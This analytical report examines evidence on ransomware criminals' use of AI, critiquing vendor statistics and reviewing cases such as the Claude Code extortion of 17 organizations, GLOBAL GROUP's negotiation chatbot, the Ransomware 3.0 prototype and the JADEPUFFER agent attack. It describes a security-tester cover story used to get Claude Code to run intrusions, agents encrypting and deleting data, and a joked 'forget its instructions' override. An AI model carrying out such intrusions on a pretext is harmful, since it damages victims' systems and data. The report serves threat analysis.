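Beaumont also alleged that MIT researchers had not disclosed advisory ties to Safe Security. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that two MIT professors sat on the company's board and that the company was funding the collaboration. The paper's title page identifies two of its authors as Safe Security employees but doesn't mention any board seats. The paper's recommendations include using AI to quantify a company's cyber risk, for which it cites a post on Safe Security's own website.

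MIT Sloan took the paper down later in 2025 and posted a note that it was updating it in response to recent reviews. It also gave an accompanying blog post a more neutral title. Siegel promised a new version as quickly as possible and told reporters that the main points were that AI use in ransomware is growing, that someone should find a way to measure it and that companies can prepare. Those points are much more modest than the claim in the paper's executive summary that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". More than a year later, no revised version seems to have appeared.

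By then, TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* had already reported that AI tools now power 80% of ransomware attacks. The headline goes further than the paper because it implies that the remaining attacks are known not to have used AI, whereas the paper only left two groups out of its count.

### Asking the victims

A survey avoids the problem of judging whole groups, since each victim answers about its own attack. However, it relies on victims knowing whether their attackers used AI.

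Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 security professionals in 12 countries, not including Canada, in March and April 2026. Among organizations that had suffered a ransomware attack, 28% said AI had made the attack significantly more effective and 37% said somewhat more effective, which together make the 65% in the headline. 9% reported no evidence of AI. Proofpoint's release does not give the exact question or the number of victims among the 953.

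The question is close to the one about cause, and harder to answer, because it is about whether AI helped and not only whether it was present. A victim can see the emails that arrived, the malicious files, its own network's records and the ransom note, but not what the attackers did on their own computers. To say that AI made the attack more effective, the victim would need to know that the attackers used it and how well they would have done without it.

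Most victims don't know whether their attackers used AI, but few can have said so. The published answers leave only 26% of respondents unaccounted for, and some of those may have said that the attackers used AI to no effect. Perhaps a few respondents had solid evidence from an investigation, but many of the rest were probably guessing from how professional the attack looked. Proofpoint encourages the same inference. When 40% of organizations said their employees had not suspected anything because the attack appeared authentic, the company took this as evidence that AI is making deception harder to spot. But as with a well-written phishing email, a convincing appearance doesn't show whether AI was used.

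How the attacks started is another reason for doubt. Proofpoint found that 34% of incidents started with phishing or other email deception, where AI's help would be easiest to notice. If that figure and the 65% cover the same attacks, at least 31% of victims believed AI had helped in an attack that started some other way.

The answers also varied by country. In the United States, 81% of victims said AI had made the attack more effective. Proofpoint put the Australian figure at 67% in a companion release, *Two Thirds of Australian Organisations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made These*. American victims may have faced more AI or may only have heard more about it, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

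The survey behind Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) collected opinions, including victims' views on whether AI had made their attack more effective. The press release states that victims "said" it had, while the report's download page states that they "confirmed" it. In the report itself, the company writes that evidence of AI involvement "was the norm, not the exception", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. Proofpoint sells protection for email and other workplace communication, and it concludes that organizations should worry less about malware and more about people and their messages. Its chief strategy officer, Ryan Kalember, was more measured than the headline, saying that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it.

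The 84% comes from a survey published on 14 October by Semperis (2026), a company that sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to what. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals at organizations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

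On the web page for its *Ransomware Risk Report* survey, Semperis writes that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack, a term the page does not define, and that 44% said attackers had exploited their own AI agents or systems. The 84% may be the sum of these two figures, though Semperis does not say so.

If that is how the company got its headline, more than half of the 84% is about attacks on AI systems. An attacker who tricks a business's AI assistant into handing over files may not have used any AI to do it. Such attacks are a real danger, but they don't show that criminals are using AI to make up for a lack of skill. The closest figure for that would be the 40%, which is well below Proofpoint's 65%.

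"Linked to" in the CBS News headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* is loose enough to cover both kinds of case. The article's opening sentence is more accurate because it gives 84% as a share of the surveyed victims, not of attacks. The two shares can differ a lot, since 69% of the respondents had suffered more than one successful attack within a year.

Some of the survey's other results suggest that respondents may have misunderstood the questions. Nearly one in five reported a physical intrusion by the attackers, which would be surprising because ransomware criminals mostly work over the internet, often from another continent. Semperis also found that 87% of attacks compromised identity systems and that only half the victims had dedicated backups for them, a gap of the sort its products fill. Such compromises are common, and Nova Scotia Power suffered one. But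 without a definition of "AI-based", the 40% figure mainly shows how many victims believe AI played a part.

### What could establish that an attacker used AI

Investigators can sometimes do better than guess, and the best evidence comes from the attackers' side.

Leaked or seized chat logs show what criminals asked a model to do and sometimes what they did with the answer. Black Basta's messages are the best public example, but they cover one group for one year and wouldn't show that a member had used a chatbot without telling colleagues.

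AI companies keep account records, which can include every request a user made and every answer the model gave. Unlike surveys, these records can tie AI to particular tasks in a particular attack. The news site Mugglehead mentions a report that Anthropic published in August 2025 about a hacker who used its model Claude to steal data from dozens of victims. Outsiders usually have to rely on the company's description of its records, and the company has no records when criminals run a freely available model on their own computers.

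An agent may also leave traces on the victim's network or on a server the attackers used. Its commands, and any notes or plans it wrote, can show how it reacted when something failed. Speed alone is weak evidence of an agent, because ordinary scripts are fast too. Baciu's hybrid case suggests that investigators can sometimes tell the agent's work from the person's within a single attack, which is more useful than giving the whole attack one label.

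Malware that queries an AI model is itself evidence of AI use, since it has to contain its requests or some way of producing them. But finding such a program does not prove that anyone attacked with it. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* reports that security analysts mistook a prototype called Ransomware 3.0 for real malware and caused alarm in the industry. University researchers had built the prototype, which became known as PromptLock and doesn't work outside a laboratory.

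Ruling AI out is much harder than confirming it. Suppose investigators study 100 attacks, confirm AI in 8, rule it out in 12 and cannot tell in the other 80. The true share could be anything from 8% to 88%. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting any of the three figures in circulation.

Evidence about whether AI made a difference to an attack is rarer still, because it requires knowing what the same attackers could have done without AI. A chat in which a programmer admits they were stuck for weeks until a chatbot found the fault would be good evidence, as would account records showing that a user doesn't understand the code the model is writing. An agent's logs are less helpful, because even a complete list of what the agent did doesn't show whether a person could have done the same by hand.

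## How criminals use AI as an aid

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes about ten cases in which criminals and state-backed groups misused the company's model Claude, or tried to. It is the best source on how criminals use AI to write malware and extort victims. The evidence for the other uses of AI listed in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's Outlook comes mostly from investigators who saw the results, and its quality varies a lot.

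### Finding flaws

To break in through a software flaw, an attacker needs one the victim has not yet fixed. Finding a new flaw takes rare skill, so many criminals wait until a software maker announces one, then try to use it before customers install the update.

Criminals can find a flaw by comparing a program's code before and after the update that fixes it, and then attack people who still run the old version. This used to be slow work for a specialist, but an LLM can read both versions and explain what changed. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help: Google* (2026) reports that attackers now use LLMs for this comparison, which leaves organizations less time to patch.

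Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) focuses on attackers who have moved from asking a model questions to having several AI agents work together. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such system exploited already patched flaws without human input. Google tracks government spies as well as criminals, so this is better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often ransomware groups do it.

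The best-documented criminal case is in an earlier edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 11 May. Several criminals were planning to attack many organizations at once through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a popular tool for managing computers through a web browser. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login step. Google told the maker, which issued a patch, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) noted that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them too.

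Google has "high confidence" that a model helped find the flaw and write the attack program. The program had a tidy textbook layout, long tutorial-style explanations, and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the program but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code.

To judge whether the criminals used AI to find the flaw, Google relies partly on the type of flaw. A programmer had written an exception into the login check that contradicted its purpose, but the software still ran normally. Automatic testing tools mostly look for crashes and would miss such a mistake, whereas an LLM can notice that code does not do what its author seems to have intended, as could a careful human reader. Google does not believe that the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so it had no record of their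 requests to settle the question.

State-backed groups have gone further. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive requests to AI to analyse known flaws and check that attack code for them worked. Google thinks the group could hardly have managed so much attack code without AI.

Statistics on how fast attackers use flaws are harder to connect to AI. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 the year before. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that attackers began using a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out.

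Comparing old and new code can't explain the negative average, however fast machines do it, because there is no new code until the patch exists. A few flaws that spies had been using for months could pull the average below zero. Kutscher discusses the figure in a passage about espionage and doesn't attribute it to AI.

### Persuading people

A criminal who wanted to trick an employee at a Canadian company used to have to write good English or French, or hire someone who could, and research the target by hand. Writing personal messages took time, so it was easier to send the same clumsy email to thousands of people. An LLM writes fluently in most major languages for almost nothing and can do some of the research.

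Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen attackers ask LLMs who reports to whom in the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies, and which outside firms those companies deal with. The answers help them write to people who have administrator access or handle sensitive data. One attacker tried to find out the exact make and model of a target's computer, and asked for photographs of the person using it. Google says attackers, like other users, most often use LLMs for research and troubleshooting.

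The best example from an actual ransomware attack is still the reassuring message that a Black Basta member had ChatGPT write to a suspicious employee. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), S-RM, a consultancy that handled more than 800 cyber incidents in 2025, found that established ransomware groups were writing noticeably more polished messages. S-RM thought LLMs were the likely reason. But it also found more affiliates working outside Russia and its neighbours, with a better feel for their victims' culture, which may explain some of the improvement.

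Better messages do not necessarily succeed more often. To measure whether they do, a researcher would have to send AI-written and human-written messages to similar groups of employees and compare how many in each group gave up a password. Investigators of real break-ins can't make that comparison because they mainly see the messages that worked.

Investigators can count how intruders got in, and those counts show no sign of a boom in email phishing. Email phishing accounted for only 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to better automatic filters and to criminals turning to the telephone instead. Voice phishing rose to 11%, second only to software flaws at 32%. AI could still have made each email more convincing while the filters improved even faster. The 6% is also a share of all intrusions, including espionage, and email deception was much more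 common among the ransomware victims in Proofpoint's survey.

### Faking a voice or a face

A deepfake lets a criminal pass for a particular person, which once took a gifted impersonator. This suits payment fraud, where the criminal only needs to convince one employee that the boss has ordered a transfer. CrowdStrike describes one such fraud, in which criminals used a video meeting to steal 25.6 million dollars. In a ransomware attack, a convincing voice might get the criminal a password, but the criminal would still have to explore the network and copy data.

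Ransomware criminals would most likely use a deepfake in a call to the IT help desk, pretending to be an employee who has lost access. Kutscher describes groups that call help desks to get past multi-factor authentication, but does not mention cloned voices. The groups may not need them, because help-desk staff at a large company rarely know what a given employee sounds like, so a caller with a convincing story can succeed without one.

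Securin, another security company, claims that ransomware criminals use cloned voices to impersonate executives and help-desk staff, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks*. The article gives no example, and neither does the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which included deepfake impersonation in its June 2026 list of things attackers already do with AI.

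Deepfakes are easy to find outside ransomware. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that a pro-Russian propaganda campaign cloned the voices of real journalists. Ransomware groups face no technical barrier to doing the same, and one probably has, but no such attack has been publicly identified. The public evidence on deepfakes is about fraud and propaganda, apart from FunkSec's fake phone call, which was a publicity stunt.

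### Writing malware

To make ransomware, a criminal used to need to know enough about encryption to stop victims from undoing it, understand Windows well, and have the patience to fix bugs. Anyone who lacked any of these had to buy or rent ransomware from someone who had all three. An LLM can now write much of the code from a description.

Anthropic's report describes the clearest case, a person in the United Kingdom who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The ransomware alone cost 400 US dollars, a fuller kit with a web console for managing victims cost 800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost 1,200. The seller told forum readers that the products were for education and research only.

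Anthropic concluded that the seller "appears" to have been unable to write or repair the encryption, or the parts that interact closely with Windows, without Claude. A request for code does not prove that someone could not have written it, because people who can program also use models to save time. Needing help to find the faults in the product is stronger evidence that a seller depends on the model.

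Anthropic calls the ransomware capable, a stronger assessment than Check Point Research gave FunkSec's. But Anthropic does not report how many people bought it or name any victims. The case is good evidence that AI let someone with little skill sell ransomware. It shows much less about the buyers, who could already rent ransomware and still had to break into a network before using it.

The same report describes a different kind of criminal, a Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well and used Claude to write data-stealing malware disguised as ordinary programs such as Zoom. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, within two hours of Claude producing the code. Anthropic thinks this may mean the malware was already in use, although malware authors also upload their own files to see whether antivirus programs detect them. The developer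 already had the necessary knowledge, so Claude mostly saved time.

Google's later reports are about malware more than ransomware. In the November 2025 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had moved on from using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour as it runs. The May 2026 edition describes two programs that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organizations. Both contain large amounts of code written by an LLM. As with FunkSec, explanatory comments helped reveal the LLM's code in one of them.

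Securin analysed thousands of ransomware victims and 117 groups from 2025, and found that criminals mainly used AI to draft messages, translate, fix scripts and do repetitive work. Only a few campaigns relied on AI for something essential, Manufacturing Business Technology reports. Securin sells AI-based security testing, so it would have little reason to play down the threat. Its description fits Black Basta's chats much better than it fits the British seller, who may be unusual.

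The Cyber Centre's Outlook connects criminals' use of AI with the spread of AI through Canadian organizations, possibly because attackers can exploit the AI their victims have installed. QUIETVAULT, a program that steals logins, checks whether the infected computer has AI tools and, if so, has them search for useful files, according to Kutscher. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports attackers who got in through AI software that had been tampered with and then tried to move on to ransomware and extortion. According to DLA Piper's summary, S-RM considers companies' careless adoption of AI agents a more pressing danger than fully autonomous attacks.

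### Sorting the stolen data: one operator and 17 organizations

Once criminals have copied a company's files, they have to find the few that would seriously hurt the victim. There may be hundreds of gigabytes of invoices, emails and scanned forms, perhaps in a language the criminals can't read. LLMs are good at reading large numbers of documents and picking out the important ones. This is not one of the five uses of AI that the Cyber Centre lists, although it does warn about criminals who look for a victim's insurance policy.

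The fullest public account of extortion with AI comes from Anthropic, which found that one person had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, against at least 17 organizations in about a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code can run commands as well as write them, so it could work on the victims' networks directly.

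The operator began with a file of standing instructions that set out preferred methods and a cover story that the operator was a security tester under contract to the companies. Claude Code then scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to log in remotely and sorted the weak ones by country. During the break-ins, it identified important systems, collected logins and advised on how to get further into the network. It also wrote malware.

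Claude then searched the files and extracted thousands of bank details, medical records and identity numbers similar to social insurance numbers, as well as technical documents under US arms-export controls. It analysed the victims' finances to work out how much each could pay. It also drew up what Anthropic calls "profit plans" for each victim, with several ways to make money from the same data: blackmail the organization, sell the data to other criminals, or target the individuals named in it.

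The ransom notes included the victim's financial figures and number of employees, along with threats based on the regulations in its industry. They appeared on screen at startup and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The operator stole data but encrypted nothing.

Anthropic gives the ransom demands as 75,000 to 500,000 US dollars in one place, a range that The Japan Times (2025) repeats, but writes elsewhere that they occasionally exceeded 500,000. Anthropic also describes the operation as "potentially affecting" 17 organizations, while the newspaper states that it did affect them. Anthropic does not reveal whether anyone paid. The ransom note and profit plan that it prints are simulated examples, not the criminal's own words.

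Anthropic names no victims, so outsiders can't check the details. The company had some reason to keep quiet about a criminal who used its product this effectively, which makes the basic story easier to believe. But the story also makes Claude look capable and Anthropic look vigilant about abuse.

In an interview with The Verge, quoted by OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a single person could now do what would once have taken "maybe a team of sophisticated actors". Klein was talking about what a sophisticated attacker can do with AI, and the operator in the extortion case knew enough to write out preferred methods in advance. In its report, Anthropic goes further and argues that AI can supply "instant expertise", so that a complex attack no longer implies a skilled attacker. The British seller is a good example of that. The extortion case is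 better evidence that AI replaces labour, so it supports the Cyber Centre's claim about resources more strongly than its claim about skill.

A year later, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported a similar finding from Google that criminals and states increasingly use AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them. In the 2025 case, Claude did so much of the technical work that the attack was close to agent-run, even though a person chose the aims and methods.

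In a smaller example of sorting from the same Anthropic report, a member of a Russian-speaking crime forum used Claude to process logs from malware that copies people's browser data, and built profiles of the victims from the websites they visited. The member then showed off the method on the forum, where others could adopt it.

Anthropic published all this about a week before the Outlook's cut-off date. The Cyber Centre's note on AI does not cite it, though it would have been much stronger support than the three pages the note does cite.

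### Negotiating the ransom

Ransomware criminals have to answer each victim's messages in decent English, during the victim's hours, and keep track of what they have already promised. Black Basta had people to do this. GLOBAL GROUP offered a chatbot to affiliates who work alone, with several victims at once, and have no staff for it.

GLOBAL GROUP was a RaaS brand that appeared on a crime forum in June 2025. In *GLOBAL GROUP*, an analysis for the security company EclecticIQ, Büyükkaya (2025) judged with medium confidence that the brand was an older operation, BlackLock, under a new name. BlackLock's reputation had suffered after researchers exposed its website. GLOBAL GROUP promised affiliates 85% of each ransom, a control panel that worked on a phone, and AI to help them negotiate. Büyükkaya thought the AI would be most useful to affiliates who do not speak English.

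GLOBAL GROUP's ransom note linked to a page where a chatbot opened the conversation with the victim. While a timer ran, the page invited the victim to upload one locked file, which the group would unlock for free to prove it could. Affiliates could watch and take over at any time. Researchers at Picus Security concluded that the chatbot saved affiliates work and kept negotiations going when no affiliate was present, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*. They found little else new in the group's software.

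In one negotiation, the group demanded 9.5 bitcoin, then worth about 1 million US dollars, within 48 hours. Büyükkaya attributes the demand to an affiliate, and it is unclear how much of the negotiating the chatbot did. Some of what is known about the group's tools comes from its own promotional video.

Few other groups seem to have had such a chatbot at the time. IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025) cites two people who help victims respond to attacks. James Turgal of the security firm Optiv said a few groups were using automated negotiation. Grayson North of GuidePoint Security had not yet come across it, although some messages North had seen read as if an LLM had written them.

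North also said that a chatbot might change the bargaining because appeals to sympathy would be useless against it. Negotiators for small companies often make such appeals, for example by pleading that the business is just two brothers without a million dollars. But chatbots make mistakes, and a badly made one might give something away. North joked about telling it to forget its instructions and hand over the key for a penny, but would not recommend trying this in a real negotiation and expected to ask for a human instead.

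None of this shows that chatbots get more victims to pay. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security workers, writes that innovations such as GLOBAL GROUP's chatbot increased the chances of payment. That is plausible, but Büyükkaya reports no payments, and the group's later history gives the claim little support. By the time Intrinsec published *Global Group* (2025), the group had claimed more than 30 victims but did not appear to have many affiliates, the people the chatbot was supposed to attract. It listed no new victims after 20 August 2025, eleven weeks after the first ones, and its website went offline. By then, the promoter was advertising a merger with another programme.

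(Intrinsec did see the promoter pay about 3,000 dollars to settle a dispute with another criminal, and suggests that the business may therefore have been profitable. It is a very small sum to draw that conclusion from.)

DLA Piper reports that 24% of the ransomware victims S-RM dealt with paid in 2025, up from 14% in 2024. S-RM also noticed better-written messages in 2025, but they may not explain the rise. The rate was returning toward its level in 2022, when criminals hardly had capable chatbots, so payment rates can be that high without them. S-RM's clients may also have differed between the two years. A useful test would compare victims of the same group, some of whom dealt with a chatbot and some with a person, but nobody seems to have published one.

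Still, GLOBAL GROUP is an example of automated negotiation, which the Cyber Centre's endnote in the Outlook lacks. Büyükkaya's report had been public since July 2025, seven weeks before the cut-off date, so the item on the Centre's list may well refer to GLOBAL GROUP.

### Which uses have the best evidence?

The tasks below are ranked by the strength of the public evidence that ransomware criminals use AI for them. The order would be different if they were ranked by how much AI helps. Vulnerability research might then come first, because a new flaw in popular software can let criminals into thousands of networks at once.

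| Rank | Use | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developing malware | Anthropic's records of the British seller, and Black Basta's chats | No named victim of the seller's ransomware |
| 2 | Social engineering | Black Basta's message to an employee during an attack | Effect on success in real attacks unknown |
| 3 | Vulnerability research | The zero-day that Google Threat Intelligence Group found in May 2026 | No known ransomware attack resulted |
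| 4 | Automated negotiation | GLOBAL GROUP's chatbot, which Büyükkaya and Picus Security both describe | One short-lived group, and no data on payments |
| 5 | Deepfakes | General statements by Securin and the Cyber Centre | No named ransomware case |

Social engineering ranks second, narrowly ahead of third place, because the Black Basta message comes from a real ransomware attack and from the criminals' own chats, whereas Google inferred the use of AI from a program's style. The Cyber Centre's list doesn't include sorting stolen data, which would rank near the top, just below malware. The evidence for it is essentially one case, in which AI read the files, set the ransom amount and wrote the demand.

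## AI agents that carry out an intrusion

As of the Outlook's cut-off date in September 2025, the closest publicly known case to an agent-run attack was the extortion of 17 organizations with Claude Code. By the end of November 2026, security companies had described more than a dozen campaigns in which AI agents did much of the technical work of breaking into real networks. Most were not ransomware attacks. The main exception is JADEPUFFER, in which an agent searched a server, took over a database, encrypted part of it and wrote the ransom note.

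### Agents and scripts

Criminals automated their attacks with scripts long before they had AI agents. A script is a list of instructions written in advance. It can include alternatives, such as a second password to try if the first fails, but its author has to think of each one beforehand. If something happens that the author didn't anticipate, the script stops or carries on uselessly.

An agent works in a loop. The software around the LLM gives it a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the LLM proposes the next step, often by writing a short program. The software runs the program and adds the result to the record, including any error message. The LLM then reads the record and proposes another step. It can often work out from an error message what went wrong, so nobody has to foresee the error.

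In the JADEPUFFER attack, for example, the agent asked a storage server to list its contents in one format, and the server replied in another. A simple script would have failed there, but the agent's next program read the new format and the attack continued. Any competent programmer could have made the same correction, but without the agent, one would have had to be present during the attack.

The same loop can also fail in ways a script cannot, because an LLM sometimes misreads a result or makes something up. The software then acts on the mistake as quickly as it would on a correct answer.

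### A laboratory prototype

Researchers at New York University's engineering school had built ransomware around a loop of this kind by August 2025. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, describe a program that contains instructions in plain language and no finished attack code. Once it is running on a victim's computer, it sends the instructions to an LLM, which writes the code on the spot. The attack has four phases:

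- **Reconnaissance:** the program surveys the computer and lists its files.
- **Leverage:** it picks out the files that matter most to the victim.
- **Launch:** it encrypts the files, copies them out or destroys them, depending on the kind of computer.
- **Notification:** it writes a ransom note that refers to what it found.

Within a phase, one request to the LLM produces code and another checks whether the code worked. If it didn't, the check returns advice for the next attempt.

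The team tested the prototype in settings representing a personal computer, a company's systems and an embedded device, such as the controller inside a machine. The team used only models that anyone can download, partly because commercial AI companies block requests for ransomware and suspend the accounts behind them. The models could write working parts of ransomware and keep the loop running in all three settings. They refused a few requests, including some to copy out or destroy files.

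Raz and colleagues write that the prototype carries out the whole ransomware campaign with no human operator, but it omits much of a real campaign. They assume that someone has already infected the computer. The prototype doesn't try to gain higher privileges, spread to other machines, hide from security software or negotiate with the victim. The attackers at Nova Scotia Power spent two weeks moving between systems and collecting logins, and the prototype attempts neither.

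The order of the phases is also fixed. The LLM decides how to do each task and which files to target, but the researchers had already planned the attack, so the prototype counts as malware that consults a model rather than as an agent.

Analysts at ESET, a Slovak security company, found a copy of the prototype in the same month, mistook it for real malware, and announced it as PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware. The prototype still shows that free models could write the necessary code ten months before JADEPUFFER.

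### JADEPUFFER

The cloud security company Sysdig published the case on 1 July 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026), who directs Sysdig's threat research, calls it "the first documented case of agentic ransomware". Clark uses the name JADEPUFFER for the criminal operator, although many news stories have used it for the agent.

The attack began on a server running Langflow, free software for building applications with LLMs. The server had a well-known flaw that lets a stranger run code on it without logging in. Once inside, the agent searched for passwords and keys, including those for AI services, cloud accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. It copied Langflow's own database and scanned the neighbouring systems. It got into the storage server with the default login, which nobody had changed. It set up a task that contacted the attacker's server every 30 minutes.

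The real target was a different server, which held a company's working databases and was open to the internet. The agent logged in with the database's most powerful account. The server also ran Nacos, which stores settings for a company's other software. The agent attacked Nacos in several ways at once, using a flaw from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020.

In the best-known episode, which came next, the agent created an administrator account for itself in Nacos but failed to log in. It sent one program that tested two possible causes, then another that deleted the account and recreated it with the password prepared differently. It sent the second program 31 seconds after the failed login, and the next login succeeded.

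The agent then encrypted all 1,342 settings stored in Nacos, deleted the originals and their history, and left a ransom note in the database. Its program had generated a random key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. According to Clark, the victim therefore could not have recovered the settings even by paying. (An agent reads what its programs display, so a copy of the key might have survived in the agent's own records. Nothing suggests that the operator kept one.)

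The agent then deleted entire databases. According to a comment in its code, the data was already backed up to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy. If the comment was wrong, the criminals had no data to return in exchange for a ransom.

Clark can't tell whether the LLM or the operator supplied the Bitcoin payment address in the note. The address is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation and appears many times in LLM training data, so the LLM may have reproduced it. However, it also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, so the operator may have supplied it.

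### Was it really an agent?

Sysdig captured more than 600 separate programs that the attacker sent through the Langflow server. It did not see the agent's instructions or the attacker's own computers, so the evidence for an AI agent comes only from those programs.

Like FunkSec's code, they are full of explanatory comments. Even the one-line programs meant to run only once have them. But the comments alone show only that an LLM wrote the code, and a person could have run it by hand.

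The corrections are better evidence because they came seconds apart and each addressed the specific cause of a failure. For example, when one deletion failed because other data depended on the database, the next program removed that obstacle first. A person copying error messages into a chatbot might manage one correction in 31 seconds but would struggle to keep up that pace through hundreds of programs.

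Clark also reports that the agent read ordinary text on the target and acted on its meaning, and did so again in sessions weeks apart. Clark calls the text "planted", which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy researchers had set up to watch attackers, although Clark does not say so. A decoy would explain why Sysdig has such a detailed record. The attack on the database server would still be real, since Clark describes that server as a separate victim's production system.

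### What the person did

Clark's first report describes the operation as driven "end-to-end" by an LLM. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark repeats the phrase but adds that a person was still heavily involved: "A human still set up and pointed the operation." Both statements can be true only if "end-to-end" refers to the steps after someone had picked the victim and prepared the servers.

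| Part of the attack | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | A person | Clark's statement to CyberScoop |
| Setting up the servers that controlled the attack | A person | The same statement |
| Obtaining the database login | Probably a person | The agent was not seen finding it |
| Searching the Langflow server and nearby systems | The agent | Captured programs |
| Taking over Nacos | The agent | Captured programs |
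| Encrypting, deleting and writing the note | The agent | Captured programs |

The database login matters most, and later reports are more definite about its origin than the first. In the original report, Clark writes that the origin is unknown. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the login in an earlier break-in. McCann (2026), in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, then reports that a human supplied it. That is the most likely explanation, but the agent could also have found the login in an earlier session that Sysdig didn't see.

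The attack still counts as agent-run, because the agent chose and carried out far more of the technical steps than the operator did. But "end-to-end" is too strong, because the agent did not choose its victim and someone had probably already given it the most valuable login.

It is less clear whether the attack needed an agent. Anyone with full access to a database open to the internet can lock or wipe it with a short script. Clark mentions earlier campaigns in which criminals attacked the same type of database and reused one contact address for thousands of victims. The agent was more useful on the Langflow server and in Nacos, where it had to work out how to proceed on its own.

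In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks the operator was an amateur. Walton's reasons are that the operator let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that anyone kept the keys, and gave no Bitcoin address for the ransom. The second reason holds only if the address was an LLM's mistake, which Clark leaves open. Walton also objects that stories about the LLM draw attention away from the person who directed it and could be held responsible.

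If Walton is right, JADEPUFFER is unusually good support for the Cyber Centre's claim that AI helps criminals get past their lack of skill, because an amateur did serious damage to a company's databases. But the same amateur could not run a working extortion business, because the victim had no reason to pay for a key that no longer existed. One attack, with a login from elsewhere and no usable key, is not enough to establish Clark's conclusion that the skill needed for ransomware has dropped to "whatever it costs to run an agent".

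### ENCFORGE

The operator soon fixed the problem with the key. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, describes a later attack through the same Langflow server, this time with a finished ransomware program called ENCFORGE. Clark links the two attacks because their ransom notes give the same contact address.

ENCFORGE encrypts the key to the files with a second key that the attacker holds, as professional ransomware does, so a victim who paid could in principle get the files back. The program looks for about 180 file types, including many that hold trained AI models and their training data. Sysdig estimates that rebuilding one such model would cost 75,000 to 500,000 US dollars. ENCFORGE doesn't steal data, and Sysdig found no website where the group threatens to publish any, so encryption is the group's only leverage.

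The agent had a narrower role this time, which was to get ENCFORGE onto the server and run it. ENCFORGE is ordinary compiled software that does the encrypting without using an LLM. Clark does not establish who wrote it or whether AI helped. When the download failed, the agent wrote six scripts in under five and a half minutes, each correcting a fault in the one before, until it had a way to reach the main system from the closed-off part where it had started.

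It is unclear how much harm this did. The last script counted the locked files, but Clark does not report the count or clearly explain how the ransomware reached the server after the download had failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (2026) states that the program swept every version of a model on shared storage in one pass, but Clark writes only that a single run would do this. The server also stayed open to the same flaw after Sysdig published its first report, which is odd for a real company and suggests that the server may have been a decoy.

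The second attack is better evidence of what the operator was preparing than of damage to a victim. Labels in the commands suggest that the operator was tracking several targets. At the time of the first attack, Clark told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not seen operations against other victims.

### Weeks of work in hours

Other investigators have described agents that broke into networks but did not encrypt anything. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a case from the security company Sygnia in which a lone attacker used agents to do in 72 hours what would normally have taken weeks.

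A case from September 2026 was faster still. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach a company's network within hours. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, a German review of their report, puts the time at under ten hours. Unit 42 thinks people would have needed about two weeks. The agents used only flaws that were already known. The attacker also left the victim an 80-page audit of its security.

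The two-week figure is an estimate, since nobody carried out the same attack by hand. Comparisons with older cases are no more reliable. The attackers at Nova Scotia Power took 37 days from the first click to the encryption, but they may have been inactive on many of those days.

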